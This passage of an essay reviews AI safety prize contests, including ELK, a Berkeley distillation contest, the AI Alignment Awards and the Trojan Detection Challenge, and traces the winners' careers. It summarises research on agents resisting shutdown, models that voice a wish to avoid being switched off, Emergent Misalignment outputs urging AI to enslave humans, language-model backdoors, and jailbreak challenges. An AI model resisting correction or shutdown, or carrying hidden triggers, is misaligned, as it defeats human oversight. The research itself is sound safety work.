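Dalrymple suggested that ARC give 25 per cent of his own $5,000 prize to Viteri, and believed that it did. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he explained that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea without an earlier comment by Viteri. He divided the credit by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, since it would not have won by itself, and half the value if it comes second, which averages to 25 per cent.

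Excluding Karnofsky and the awards for earlier proposals, 33 people won or shared main prizes over the whole contest. At least six were insiders. Abram Demski worked at MIRI, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar worked on safety at DeepMind, and Nate Thomas ran Redwood Research, an alignment organisation. Beth Barnes had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and by that spring *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* listed her as a mentor for new researchers. Hilton, Krasheninnikov, Mary Phuong of DeepMind and Carl Shulman, who had written about AI risk for years, probably bring the total to ten.

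Insiders therefore made up at least two in eleven of the ELK winners, and probably about three in ten. In the AI Alignment Prize, they had won or shared 11 of the 17 awards. The difference would shrink if more of the remaining ELK winners turned out to be insiders, but one would expect a lower share of insiders when the judges tell everyone their objections in advance.

Only two of the 14 AI Alignment Prize winners, Demski and Maxwell, also won main prizes in this contest. ARC gave Maxwell $2,000 for a proposal before he won in the contest itself. He is the clearest example of a hobbyist who won repeatedly, although Christiano had a say in all three awards. "P" might also have won in both contests, but nobody can check that or trace what P did next. The same is true of the people who received honourable mentions, because ARC did not name them.

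### What the winners did next

Marks comes closest to the recruit ARC said it wanted. According to his homepage, *Samuel Marks*, his doctorate was in p-adic Hodge theory and prismatic cohomology, branches of pure mathematics with no connection to AI. His earliest safety posts on LessWrong seem to date from April 2022, two months after the contest closed, and one of them was about ELK. That summer he was one of 31 fellows in the first full-scale cohort of MATS. By December he was writing about the progress of student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT.

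Marks finished his doctorate in 2023 and then took a postdoctoral post in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, according to MATS's *Sam Marks*, and has become a mentor at MATS. MATS says one of the team's problems is detecting when a language model is lying in cases where its visible behaviour gives little away, which is very close to the problem for which ARC paid him $20,000.

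The contest may have recruited Marks, a mathematician who had no visible record in AI safety, won the largest prize in the first batch, and was training for a safety career within months. But he was presumably already interested if he spent January on a dense report about AI deception, and he might have applied to MATS anyway. MATS could also have chosen him without the contest result, because it asked applicants for written answers to questions set by each mentor. The prize probably made more difference to Marks's career than the AI Alignment Prize made to that of Alexander Turner, who was already set on a safety career when he won. It is hard to say how much more without knowing what Marks had planned before he entered.

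Other winners moved towards the field. Adam Jermyn, who shared a winning proposal with Nicholas Schiefer, was an astrophysicist and later joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. Hoagy Cunningham led a well-known 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. He later joined Anthropic too. As with Marks, this may be only a selection effect.

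At least two winners later worked at ARC. Hilton joined its research team, and Barnes started its work on evaluating dangerous capabilities, which later became the independent evaluator METR. Both had worked at OpenAI while Christiano was there, so ARC hardly needed a contest to find them. Anyone who wanted a job at ARC in 2022 had to apply separately and complete a two-hour interview, a day on site and, where possible, a longer trial. ARC did not say in its results whether any entry had led to an interview.

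ARC later began relying on longer trials. Most members of its team now start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. An employer learns far more from a trial of that length than from a contest entry, but the candidate has to commit much more and may have to leave a job. A contest could still help earlier, by showing people that they might be good enough to apply.

### Few new ideas, but a possible test of aptitude

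The contest produced few new ideas for the money it cost. Several of the 197 proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches that its very small staff had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Xu said afterwards that he and his colleagues had spent about nine months on the problem. He still put the chance of a solution that would work in every conceivable case at perhaps one in three.

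The same convergence looks like a better result if the contest aimed to find people. Strangers who work alone and arrive at the ideas of professional researchers show that they can reason in the way the job requires. But all of them started from the same report, with the same examples of promising strategies, so part of the agreement may come from the report rather than from independent talent. And if 33 people pass a test, an employer with one or two vacancies can't tell from it which of them to hire.

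As a rough guide, an ARC researcher said that someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment would look like a "pretty good fit" for the field if they produced a decent proposal after about 30 hours, split equally between reading the report, clearing up confusions and working on the idea. Someone who had already thought a lot about alignment should need two to eight hours, and many existing researchers less than one. The researcher considered success within these times a good sign but did not treat failure as a bad sign, because a good researcher might well take longer.

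The times people reported fit this scale fairly well. One person with a strong alignment background needed about five hours to master the report and then one hour to produce a proposal. Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, took 20 to 30 hours to produce the proposals that would have won him $15,000. But he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, which few outsiders could do. He did not think his proposals were substantive progress on alignment, and valued them mainly as proof that he had understood the problem.

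ARC knew how long entrants had worked only if they chose to report it, so it could not apply this scale to the entries. A polished proposal might have come from a gifted newcomer in a weekend or from an experienced researcher in an afternoon. An organiser looking for talent would need to ask about background and time spent, and entrants would have a reason to understate both.

The marking was also noisy. ARC acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. One prizewinner argued under the results that ARC had wrongly grouped another of their proposals, which had received an honourable mention, with ideas that hidden messages could defeat. An ARC researcher initially defended the decision, then realised he had been looking at a different submission by the same person.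 After several exchanges he agreed that the proposal was more promising than the others in its group, but sketched a new counterexample that he thought would break it and had not yet fully worked out. Most entrants would not have had the confidence or patience to argue for that long.

Even perfect judging would have measured only one kind of ability. The game rewarded people who could reason about imaginary worst cases, and some readers thought the worst-case standard was a mistake because it ruled out the most promising directions. Someone good at running experiments on real models could easily have lost or seen no reason to enter. Marks's later success in interpretability suggests that a person can have both abilities, though he is only one example.

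Still, all the prizes together cost about as much as employing one researcher for a year at ARC, which was offering salaries of $150,000 to $400,000. If the contest brought even one capable person into the field a year or two early, it may have been worth the money, regardless of whether the ideas submitted proved useful.

The contest could also have put people off. One machine-learning engineer with seven years' experience thought of two strategies after two hours of reading, but was reluctant to submit them for fear of wasting ARC's time until others replied that ARC would want to see them. One entrant, who had apparently received no detailed feedback, decided that because ARC had hundreds of submissions to read, its silence was at most a weak signal and did not mean "you're not cut out for this". Another had spent a long time in what seemed to be "blind alleys" and was unsure what that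 implied about their fitness for the field, but had learned some basic machine learning along the way.

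## A student contest in explaining alignment research, 2022

In the spring of 2022, soon after ARC had paid its ELK winners, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a much smaller contest with an easier task. Entrants had to pick an existing piece of alignment research and explain it more clearly than its author had. The group was part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to help others.

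Aris Richardson ran the contest mainly to find people. In *Calling for Student Submissions*, Richardson (2022) hoped to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment and to let students test whether the work suited them. Students at any university in the world could enter, including those about to start or just finishing. Doctoral students were also eligible, but Richardson didn't advertise this, to avoid intimidating undergraduates, and excluded professionals for the same reason. In the AI Alignment Prize, beginners had competed with salaried researchers, and some of the beginners seem to have been discouraged. The student rule also excluded self-taught people outside universities. One reader asked Richardson to admit them, without success.

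### Why explaining asks less of a beginner

The group EA Berkeley asked entrants for a clearer explanation of the research and a new example or application. They could also attempt their own solution to the problem.

To propose an original solution, a beginner needs to know what researchers have already tried and why it failed. Explaining a paper is more manageable because the student starts from an idea that someone in the field already takes seriously and can check each sentence against the original. The student will also have studied one piece of research closely, even if the explanation is bad.

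There was also some demand for explanations. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had just published a call for "distillers", arguing that many technical researchers write up their results badly. He had published one of his own posts about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it was so much work. *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a LessWrong reference page, cites an essay by Chris Olah, who founded a journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Olah compared badly explained research to the debt that programmers build up when they take shortcuts.

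Explaining research takes less background knowledge than doing original research but can take a lot of time. One person who distilled a post by Wentworth understood the mathematics in two or three hours but needed about three days to write the piece. It also took about two hours of Wentworth's time. A reader of the contest announcement worried that an explanation could look good but contain mistakes only a specialist would notice. Richardson therefore recruited judges who worked on alignment.

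*Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), by the Berkeley student Adam Khoja, won first prize. It explained Wentworth's research programme on which kinds of agent survive in a given environment, whether evolution, a market or an engineer does the selecting. Khoja imagined two robots that mop and polish floors. The first wants a polished floor until it has one, and then wants an unpolished one, so it never leaves the room. The second finishes and moves on. An engineer who keeps the better designs will end up with robots that have stable preferences. Khoja used the example to introduce theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the most successful agents choose whatever has the highest expected value, and he explained why those conditions often fail in the real world.

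One reader thought this was probably the best-written entry they had seen, but said Khoja had got a technical point about the robots' goals slightly wrong. Another reader thought the passage was defensible. Khoja offered to make corrections once the results were out.

### Entries and prizes

Richardson received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting revisions and duplicates. A separate form for people who were interested but had not yet entered collected 165 names.

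| | On the interest form | Entries | Entries per 100 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| Elsewhere | 135 | 43 | 32 |
| Total | 165 | 48 | 29 |

The last column is approximate, because some entrants may not have filled in the interest form. Berkeley had the most advertising but the lower rate of entry, although the difference could be due to chance because there were so few people.

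The first prize was $2,500 and the second $1,250. Six entrants won $500 each, nine won $250 each, and three received honourable mentions. The 17 prizes totalled $9,000, slightly more than the average main prize in the ELK contest. The prize money averaged about $190 per entry, compared with about $1,400 for ELK. More than a third of the entries won money, which is closer to the "gradual rewards" that Slepnev had recommended for beginners after the AI Alignment Prize closed.

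The contest took 60 to 80 hours of Richardson's time and about 70 hours of other people's, or roughly three hours per entry. The 70 hours included advertising, fundraising and judging.

One reader suggested paying everyone who met a fixed standard, perhaps $200 each. Richardson could not think of a standard that would reliably reflect quality. For example, a rule requiring 1,000 words on two papers might exclude an excellent 1,500-word entry on one paper.

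Two of the five judges scored each entry for depth of understanding, clarity, length, originality and accessibility. They could add points for other merits, and also gave an overall rating out of ten. Richardson divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This kept entries with harsh judges from being at a disadvantage.

Both judges rated 19 of the 48 entries above average. If each judge had rated about half the entries above average and they had agreed only by chance, the expected number would be 12. The judges therefore probably agreed more often than they would have by chance, though the scores were still noisy. Richardson also reviewed entries on which the judges had disagreed. One disagreement came from a mistake in the recorded scores, and that entry received $500.

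### How entrants heard of the contest

Richardson hired two students to advertise the contest part-time at Berkeley. They put up flyers where computer science and mathematics students gathered, posted in online groups and ran a stall. The stall attracted nobody, probably because students were revising for final exams. The flyers seemed to work much better, since nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had found the contest through them. Most of the Berkeley entries came from students who had never been in contact with the effective altruism group.

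But only five entries came from Berkeley, so "nearly half" means two people and "most" means three or four. One more entrant who had heard about the contest from a friend could have changed Richardson's advice to other organisers. Students new to the group may also not have been new to AI safety, because anyone can read about it online.

Elsewhere, entrants most often mentioned digital advertising, followed by their local effective altruism or AI safety group. On the interest form, people mentioned local groups most often. Many of the people the contest reached were therefore already in contact with a group that could have introduced them to AI safety without a prize.

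An earlier, smaller Berkeley contest gives slightly better evidence of new recruits. It drew only seven entries, but Richardson found two talented computer science students among the entrants who had never encountered AI safety and wanted to learn more. After the distillation contest, a couple of the new Berkeley students joined summer reading groups or came to social events, and one planned to attend an effective altruism conference.

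### One check on the winner's ability

Richardson asked Wentworth for feedback, and Wentworth judged Khoja to be at about the right level for MATS, which was high praise for a student in a contest meant for beginners. MATS is the research fellowship that Sam Marks joined that summer. *Dane Sherburn*, MATS's profile of a former fellow, describes a programme with seven mentors, five weeks of online study and eight weeks of research in Berkeley.

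Wentworth was in a good position to judge whether Khoja had understood the research, because it was his own. He may also have liked Khoja for explaining it so well. Richardson took Wentworth's opinion as a sign that the contest could identify talent to some degree. But to show that, someone would have had to assess several losing entrants in the same way, preferably without knowing who had won. If Wentworth had thought half of them were also ready for MATS, the judges' ranking would have done little to identify talent.

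### What became of the winners

Richardson's results named eight people who won $500 or more.

| Winner | University | Prize | AI safety work before the contest | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Khoja | UC Berkeley | $2,500 | Unknown | Researcher at the Center for AI Safety |
| Gabriel Wu | Harvard | $1,250 | Unknown | Alignment researcher at OpenAI |
| Callum McDougall | Cambridge | $500 | Yes, a forum post in 2021 | Interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind |
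| Harrison Gietz | Louisiana State | $500 | Unknown | Works on AI grants at Longview |
| Jasper Day | Edinburgh | $500 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sasha Sato | UC Berkeley | $500 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chinmay Deshpande | Harvard | $500 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yash Dave | UC Berkeley | $500 | Unknown | Unknown |

At least four of the eight winners now work in AI safety or fund it. Khoja, Wu and Gietz were studying mathematics or computer science, so they were probably hobbyists or newcomers rather than insiders. This group is quite different from the winners of the AI Alignment Prize. But students who explain alignment papers in their spare time are already unusually interested in the subject, so the four careers may be mostly a selection effect.

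McDougall, whose name the results spelled "McDougal", was already at least a hobbyist. *Natural Abstraction*, a LessWrong index, lists a long post of his from December 2021 on another of Wentworth's ideas. He was therefore explaining Wentworth's work months before Wentworth called for distillers or Berkeley offered money, and the contest rewarded an ability he had already shown in public. According to his forum profile, *Callum McDougall*, he went on to found ARENA, which teaches people technical skills for AI safety research. He then spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to Google DeepMind. Conmy, a research engineer there, lists him as first author of the 2025 technical paper on Gemma Scope 2.

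Khoja does technical and policy research, according to his author page at the online magazine AI Frontiers. He co-wrote *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper on whether AI safety benchmarks measure progress in safety, with Dan Hendrycks and others. Before the contest closed, a colleague of Hendrycks commented on the announcement that they would both love someone to distil Hendrycks's papers. Khoja chose Wentworth's work instead, so this is not evidence that the contest brought him and Hendrycks together.

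Gietz took part in research programmes at MATS and the Center for AI Safety, according to Longview's *Harrison Gietz*. He then directed the ERA Fellowship and co-directed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, where he supported more than 40 research projects. He now investigates possible grants in AI.

### Gabriel Wu's change of plan

Wu is the only winner with a published account of his plans after the contest. His entry explained the well-known result that the same small pattern, added to almost any photograph, can make an image classifier mislabel it. In 2023, a year after winning $1,250, he still expected to become an academic. According to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), he told Naomi Bashkansky, a fellow member of Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, that he could not see himself leaving that path. She replied that it was his duty to work on AI safety, even if academia would be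 more comfortable. By March 2024 he was directing the student team and planning a career in AI safety.

Wu later worked at ARC, according to Caltech's notice for his talk *Teaching LLMs to Confess* (2026). He spoke about training a model to report its own misbehaviour by rewarding honest confessions separately from its other work. He is now at OpenAI, and MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists him as a mentor, so he helps to train fellows in the programme that Wentworth had used to judge Khoja.

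The prize probably did not decide Wu's career, since a year later he expected to go into academia. Bashkansky's argument probably mattered more, although the story comes from a magazine profile of her and Wu may have had other reasons. The contest could have had an indirect effect by drawing him into the student team, where he had the conversation. But the team was founded that same spring, so he might equally have joined it first and heard of the contest there.

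### Whether a small prize can work as a credential

A prize gives other people a reason to think a student may be worth meeting, though the few hundred dollars is unlikely to change anyone's career. After the contest, people asked Richardson for the winners' details to invite them to events. Others wanted recommendations of promising students for mentoring, and Richardson could point to the entries as evidence. Richardson had planned for this by publishing the winners' names, though students could use a pseudonym.

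This kind of credential should help most when a student has few others. In 2022, a Harvard undergraduate had a famous university on his CV and a local AI safety group to join. Gietz was at Louisiana State, so a prize from a panel of alignment researchers may have helped him more when he applied to research programmes, though it is unknown whether he mentioned it. The short biographies of Khoja, Wu, McDougall and Gietz all leave the prize out, which is unsurprising now that they have much stronger credentials. A small prize may be useful only for a student's first one or two applications.

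A mentor could also ignore the prize and read the entry. Wentworth, commenting on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, thought that good explainers should be unusually easy to spot, because even people with less expertise can judge their work. If so, the prize mostly saves the mentor from reading 48 essays. Wentworth also admitted that his call for distillers had not addressed the main obstacle to getting more good explanations. Another LessWrong reader had begun to wince at the word "distillation" in a title, because so many of the writers were still learning. A glut of beginners' essays annoys readers, but it also makes a judged shortlist more useful to anyone looking for students to train.

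Richardson also gained experience that could serve as a credential. Richardson had studied psychology rather than computer science, and by 2023 was answering applicants' questions about the MATS summer programme.

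## The AI Alignment Awards, 2022 to 2023

In November 2022, Akash Wasil announced the AI Alignment Awards, a contest that invited beginners to submit original ideas on either of two open problems in alignment. This was a harder task than explaining other people's papers. Open Philanthropy funded the prizes, which could reach $100,000, though the organizers expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

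The organisers most wanted to reach people who had never done alignment research, so the contest is a fairly direct test of whether prizes find unknown talent. Keeping professionals out, as Richardson had at Berkeley, would have made it a cleaner test. But when a reader asked whether people already working full-time on alignment should stay away, the organisers encouraged them to enter.

### Wrong goals and the off switch

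The first problem was goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Entrants could propose ways to prevent or detect this, explain when to expect it, or find new examples. The organisers suggested looking for a system that is trained to optimise only for its next ten steps but learns to plan much further ahead.

The second was the shutdown problem. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Rewarding it for shutting down can instead lead it to try to get its off switch pressed. In the 2015 corrigibility paper, Nate Soares and his colleagues tried to balance the rewards so that the agent would have no preference either way. They found that such an agent would have no reason to keep the switch working.

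The organisers knew of only a handful of serious attempts at these problems. Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, replied that its technical side was mostly solved and listed ten papers, some of them his own. Most of the papers described agents that are indifferent to being switched off, or agents that stop and ask a person when they are unsure. Other readers doubted that methods that work for simplified mathematical agents would also work for real systems. A newcomer who read only the 2015 paper could easily have missed this debate.

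### Five hundred words

Entrants first sent in a summary of no more than 500 words. The organisers planned to ask for longer versions of promising summaries, so that nobody would spend weeks on proofs or experiments before getting feedback. People could enter as many times as they liked.

The organisers accidentally posted an old version of the rules, with a 1,000-word limit and a deadline of 1 December. They replaced it after a reader listed the contradictions. The correct deadline was 1 March 2023, which they later moved to 1 May.

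Junior researchers would screen the entries if there were many, and senior researchers would choose the winners. Under the old rules, judges would have marked the entries without knowing who wrote them. A quarter of the marks were for understanding the problem, half for explaining how the proposal addressed it or advanced the field, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. A proposal that would not work could therefore get a high mark, which makes sense for a contest meant to find promising people.

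### How the judges looked to outsiders

The contest's website named four judges: Soares, who ran MIRI; Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI; John Wentworth; and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge. A machine-learning researcher skimmed the judges' publication records and found a single first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralisation.

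The critic knew Ngo, thought him brilliant, and expected the panel to judge well, but worried about how the contest would look. Researchers outside the alignment community might conclude that the community had hundreds of thousands of dollars to give away but could not find one senior machine-learning researcher who took its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. That contest had more precise criteria and a larger panel. He expected large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even if the judging was fair.

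The organisers answered that the contest was not aimed mainly at established machine-learning researchers, though they were welcome to enter. They had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about the two problems. Langosco had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation and Soares the founding paper on corrigibility. The organisers considered the panel reasonably but not extremely well credentialed, and several machine-learning researchers who had seen the plans had not called it extremely weird. The organisers also thought nobody had yet defined the problems precisely enough for exact marking criteria.

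The critic was not persuaded and predicted that more than 60 per cent of the people in their lab would react badly if they looked up the judges. Many of those people had presumably never worked on alignment, so they belonged to the contest's main audience even if their professors did not. The organisers' reply therefore only partly answers the objection. A student who has never heard of MIRI may well ask a supervisor whether a contest is respectable before spending a month on it.

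Holtman had a different complaint about the panel. He associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, which he considered a minority position within AI safety, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. He also thought that calling a 500-word essay contest a research contest might offend working researchers, though he objected less once he learned that longer versions would follow. He volunteered to judge, and the organisers asked him to email them, but he did not become a judge. Langosco, Thomas Larsen, David Udell and Peter Barnett judged the first round, and Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the second.

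Grant records support the description of the judges as a small circle. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists Larsen and Langosco as guest managers of the fund. It also lists research grants of $180,000 to Wentworth and $100,000 to Udell, and a grant of $4,099 to Barnett for equipment. Five of the seven judges therefore had ties to one grantmaker. This does not suggest that they judged unfairly, but it means that someone new to the field was submitting work to people who mostly worked in the same professional circle.

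### Who won

In July 2023 AI Alignment Awards reported 118 submissions and seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, which add up to $61,000. About one entry in 17 won a final prize, compared with about one in six for ELK. The organisers also gave honourable mentions of $1,000. They reported five but listed six, including one person who did not want to be named.

The organisers did not give the winners' affiliations, and some winners left little public trace.

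| Winner | Problem | Prize | Position at the deadline | Category | Contest before or after the move into AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety | Insider | After |
| Thane Ruthenis | Goals | $11,000 | Independent alignment researcher | Probably insider | After |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
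| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goals | $6,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | $6,000 | Researchers on an Anthropic paper | Perez insider, the others probably | After |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goals | $5,000 | Doctoral student in philosophy | Hobbyist or newcomer | Unclear |

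Insiders and probable insiders won three of the seven prizes and $33,000 of the $61,000 in prize money. The other four prizes went to people who might have been newcomers. If they all were, the contest did much better at reaching outsiders than the AI Alignment Prize, which went mostly to insiders.

But an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that someone was new to the field. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 327 grantees in this period asked it not to publish reports on their grants, so a winner could have had a grant with no public report. Sousa compared his method to ARC's work on approximate proofs, which suggests he had followed recent alignment research. De Font-Reaulx looks more like a newcomer, since he acknowledged that he needed to connect his ideas more closely to the existing alignment literature and hoped to do that later.

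Perez's team were the clearest insiders. They entered a paper that Anthropic had released in December 2022, a few weeks after the contest opened, on using language models to write tests for other language models. They generated 154 sets of test questions and found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinions. They also found that training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. The team must have done most of this work before anyone announced a prize, as Everitt and Hutter had with their winning paper in 2018.

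The organisers divided the $6,000 among Ringer, Lukosiute and Nguyen, excluding Perez as "an advisor to the project". They presumably meant the contest, although their announcement had not listed Perez among its advisers. The award is some evidence against Holtman's fear about the panel, since it went to a large set of experiments on existing models rather than a call for scientific revolution. Ngo, whom Holtman had not associated with such calls, wrote the published comment on the entry.

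### Paying for understanding

Ruthenis won the joint second-largest prize for a proposal that Wentworth did not find especially promising. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people feel love for their children, which usually leads to the same result. Ruthenis argued that AI systems will similarly learn goals that lead to the one their designers are training for. Each goal a system learns would also affect which goals it learns next, so a designer could not predict the final set without following the steps in between. He offered a mathematical framework for the first claim and only a sketch of the second. Wentworth praised his unusually strong grasp of an aspect of alignment that people who understand the rest of the problem often miss.

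The judges treated other rough ideas in the same way. Sousa proposed explaining an AI system through a series of progressively simpler circuits, ending with one small enough to check completely. Ngo called the entry rough but thought several of its ideas could be promising. Nelson wanted an agent to see shutdown as a chance to have its mistaken beliefs corrected before someone switched it on again. This gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown only while it is unsure of its true objective. Ngo also pointed out that the plan would probably require ways to find out what a powerful model believes.

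De Font-Reaulx began by noting that people can often predict one another's preferences about things nobody has considered before. He thought they can do this because values have a structure, in which we want one thing because we believe it leads to another. An AI that learned this structure could predict preferences it had never been told about. Wentworth found the idea new and interesting but technically undeveloped. A reader replied that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had already worked on something similar. The exchange gives some support to the critics who wanted a wider panel, because a specialist in alignment can't always tell whether an idea is new to other fields.

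Snyder's entry was a short proof, so it depended less on the judges' tastes. He showed that two reasonable-sounding requirements for an agent that does not care about being shut down cannot both hold. The version below uses invented numbers.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
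| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first requirement is that, when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average value. It therefore prefers A to B, and C to D. The second is that it prefers any action that is better whether or not shutdown happens. B is better than C in both cases, and D is better than A. The agent now prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, so its preferences run in a circle.

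Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up at least one of the two requirements. Soares expected the result to help people analyse proposals by asking which requirement each one gives up and why. A proof like this particularly suits an unknown entrant, because a judge can check it without knowing anything about the author or sharing the author's view of what counts as progress.

### Elliott Thornley and the shutdown problem

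Thornley, who won the largest prize, was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute with a background in population ethics. He began a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety in January 2023, about four months before the contest's final deadline. He had presumably applied before the contest opened in late November, so the contest probably did not cause his move into AI safety.

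His entry began with two theorems showing that the problem is harder than Soares and his colleagues had proved. Under fairly weak conditions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. Thornley then considered which of these conditions a designer could give up, and chose completeness. Completeness roughly requires that if an agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will make the agent prefer it.

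People often break this condition. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably still be torn if the law firm adds $100 to its offer. Thornley proposed building agents that similarly lack a preference between earlier and later shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect one or two coins before an early shutdown, or resist the shutdown and collect three. It prefers two coins to one if the time of shutdown is the same. It has no preference between two coins with an early shutdown and three with a late one, and adding a fourth coin to the late option would not create one. The agent can still do useful work but has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

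Thornley suggested training such an agent by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing shorter and longer runs about equally often. He admitted that this was speculative, and that an agent might develop the preferences it was trained to lack as it became more capable. Soares called the entry a great start, but wanted it to be much more concise and to explore in more depth what happens when an agent breaks the standard axioms of rational choice.

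Thornley had written in his entry that he intended to keep working on the problem, and he did. He published a version of the theorems in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024 as *The Shutdown Problem*. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), he and several colleagues tried the training method on simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to collect coins effectively while choosing fairly randomly between shorter and longer runs. He developed the wider proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). By then he had taken a postdoctoral post at MIT.

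Contest entries rarely lead so directly to a research programme, and the judges clearly recognised good work. It is less clear what the contest changed. Thornley already had a paid fellowship to study AI safety, so the prize is more likely to have influenced his choice of problem, or how quickly he wrote up his ideas, than his choice of field.

### The honourable mentions

At least two of the $1,000 recipients had been in or close to the field for some time. Ross Nordby had received $62,500 from the Long-Term Future Fund for AI safety research in August 2022, so he was an insider if the grant was still supporting him at the deadline. Daniel Eth was a guest manager of the same fund, alongside the judges Larsen and Langosco. He had first held that role two years earlier, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), so he was at least a hobbyist and probably an insider. In 2025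 he co-wrote a study of whether AI systems that automate AI research could cause an explosive acceleration in software.

Leon Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, was at least a hobbyist. Six weeks before the deadline, he and two co-authors had published a long critique of Wentworth's research programme, so he too had started working on alignment before the contest. He later led *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on what can go wrong when the people rating an AI system see only part of what it did. Nothing is known about the previous work of Ram Bharadwaj or the anonymous entrant.

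Jan Betley's best-known alignment research all dates from 2024 or later, after the contest. In 2025 he was first author of *Emergent Misalignment*, written with Owain Evans and others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then began to give misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, for example arguing that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

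Betley may be the contest's best recruit, or he may already have been on his way into the field in May 2023. Nobody has published an account of what he was planning then, or of whether the honourable mention helped him find collaborators. His later work has probably had more influence than that of most final prize winners. The judges did not necessarily make a mistake, since they were marking a proposal about shutdown and could not have seen his later experiments. But his case suggests that organisers looking for talent should keep in touch with entrants who place well below the top.

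One entrant who did not win commented under the results that taking part had been worth it because it "forced me to read more on how complex the alignment problem is". Another commenter had not heard of the competition until the winners were announced, and asked when the next one would be.

### One repeat winner

AI Alignment Awards named 15 people as winners or honourable mentions. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) list of winners, only one of them, Ruthenis, had won a main prize for ELK. None had won the AI Alignment Prize. Others may have received honourable mentions for ELK, but ARC did not publish those names. The small overlap suggests that the contest reached different people from its predecessors. It may also mean that earlier winners such as Marks were starting careers in the field and no longer needed prizes.

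Ruthenis remained an independent researcher. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects, he said that he had done grant-funded alignment research "for several years". He listed his ELK and AI Alignment Awards prizes as part of his track record and gave Wentworth as his main reference. Unlike the Berkeley winners who dropped their prize from their biographies, he had no employer to name. A contest win apparently remains a useful credential for years for someone in that position.

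The money may also have lasted him longer than it would have lasted an employee in San Francisco. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) wrote that $40,000 would cover him for a year because living costs were low in his country. At that rate, his $11,000 prize would have paid for about three months of research. But he doubted he would find a steady income, and expected only the Long-Term Future Fund to support work as far from mainstream language-model research as his.

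His project is to produce a detailed model of the world that people can read and that has no goals of its own. People could then use its knowledge to solve the harder problems of AI safety without first building a powerful agent. After winning the contest, he set aside $500 to pay readers between $5 and $100 for finding important flaws in the plan or sending him useful information. In a later update on Manifund, he said he expected to finish the first of the project's five steps during 2027.

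## Competitions for machine-learning practitioners, 2022 to 2025

A few judges decided who won the AI Alignment Awards. Insiders should have less of an advantage in competitions for machine-learning practitioners, because a computer scores many of the entries.

The best-documented example is the Trojan Detection Challenge, which Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and others ran in 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A trojan, or back door, is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. In 2022 entrants had to find and describe trojans in image-recognition networks, or plant trojans that existing detectors would miss. In 2023 they had to recover the triggers planted in a language model, or write a program that made a safety-trained model misbehave.

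### Who won in 2022

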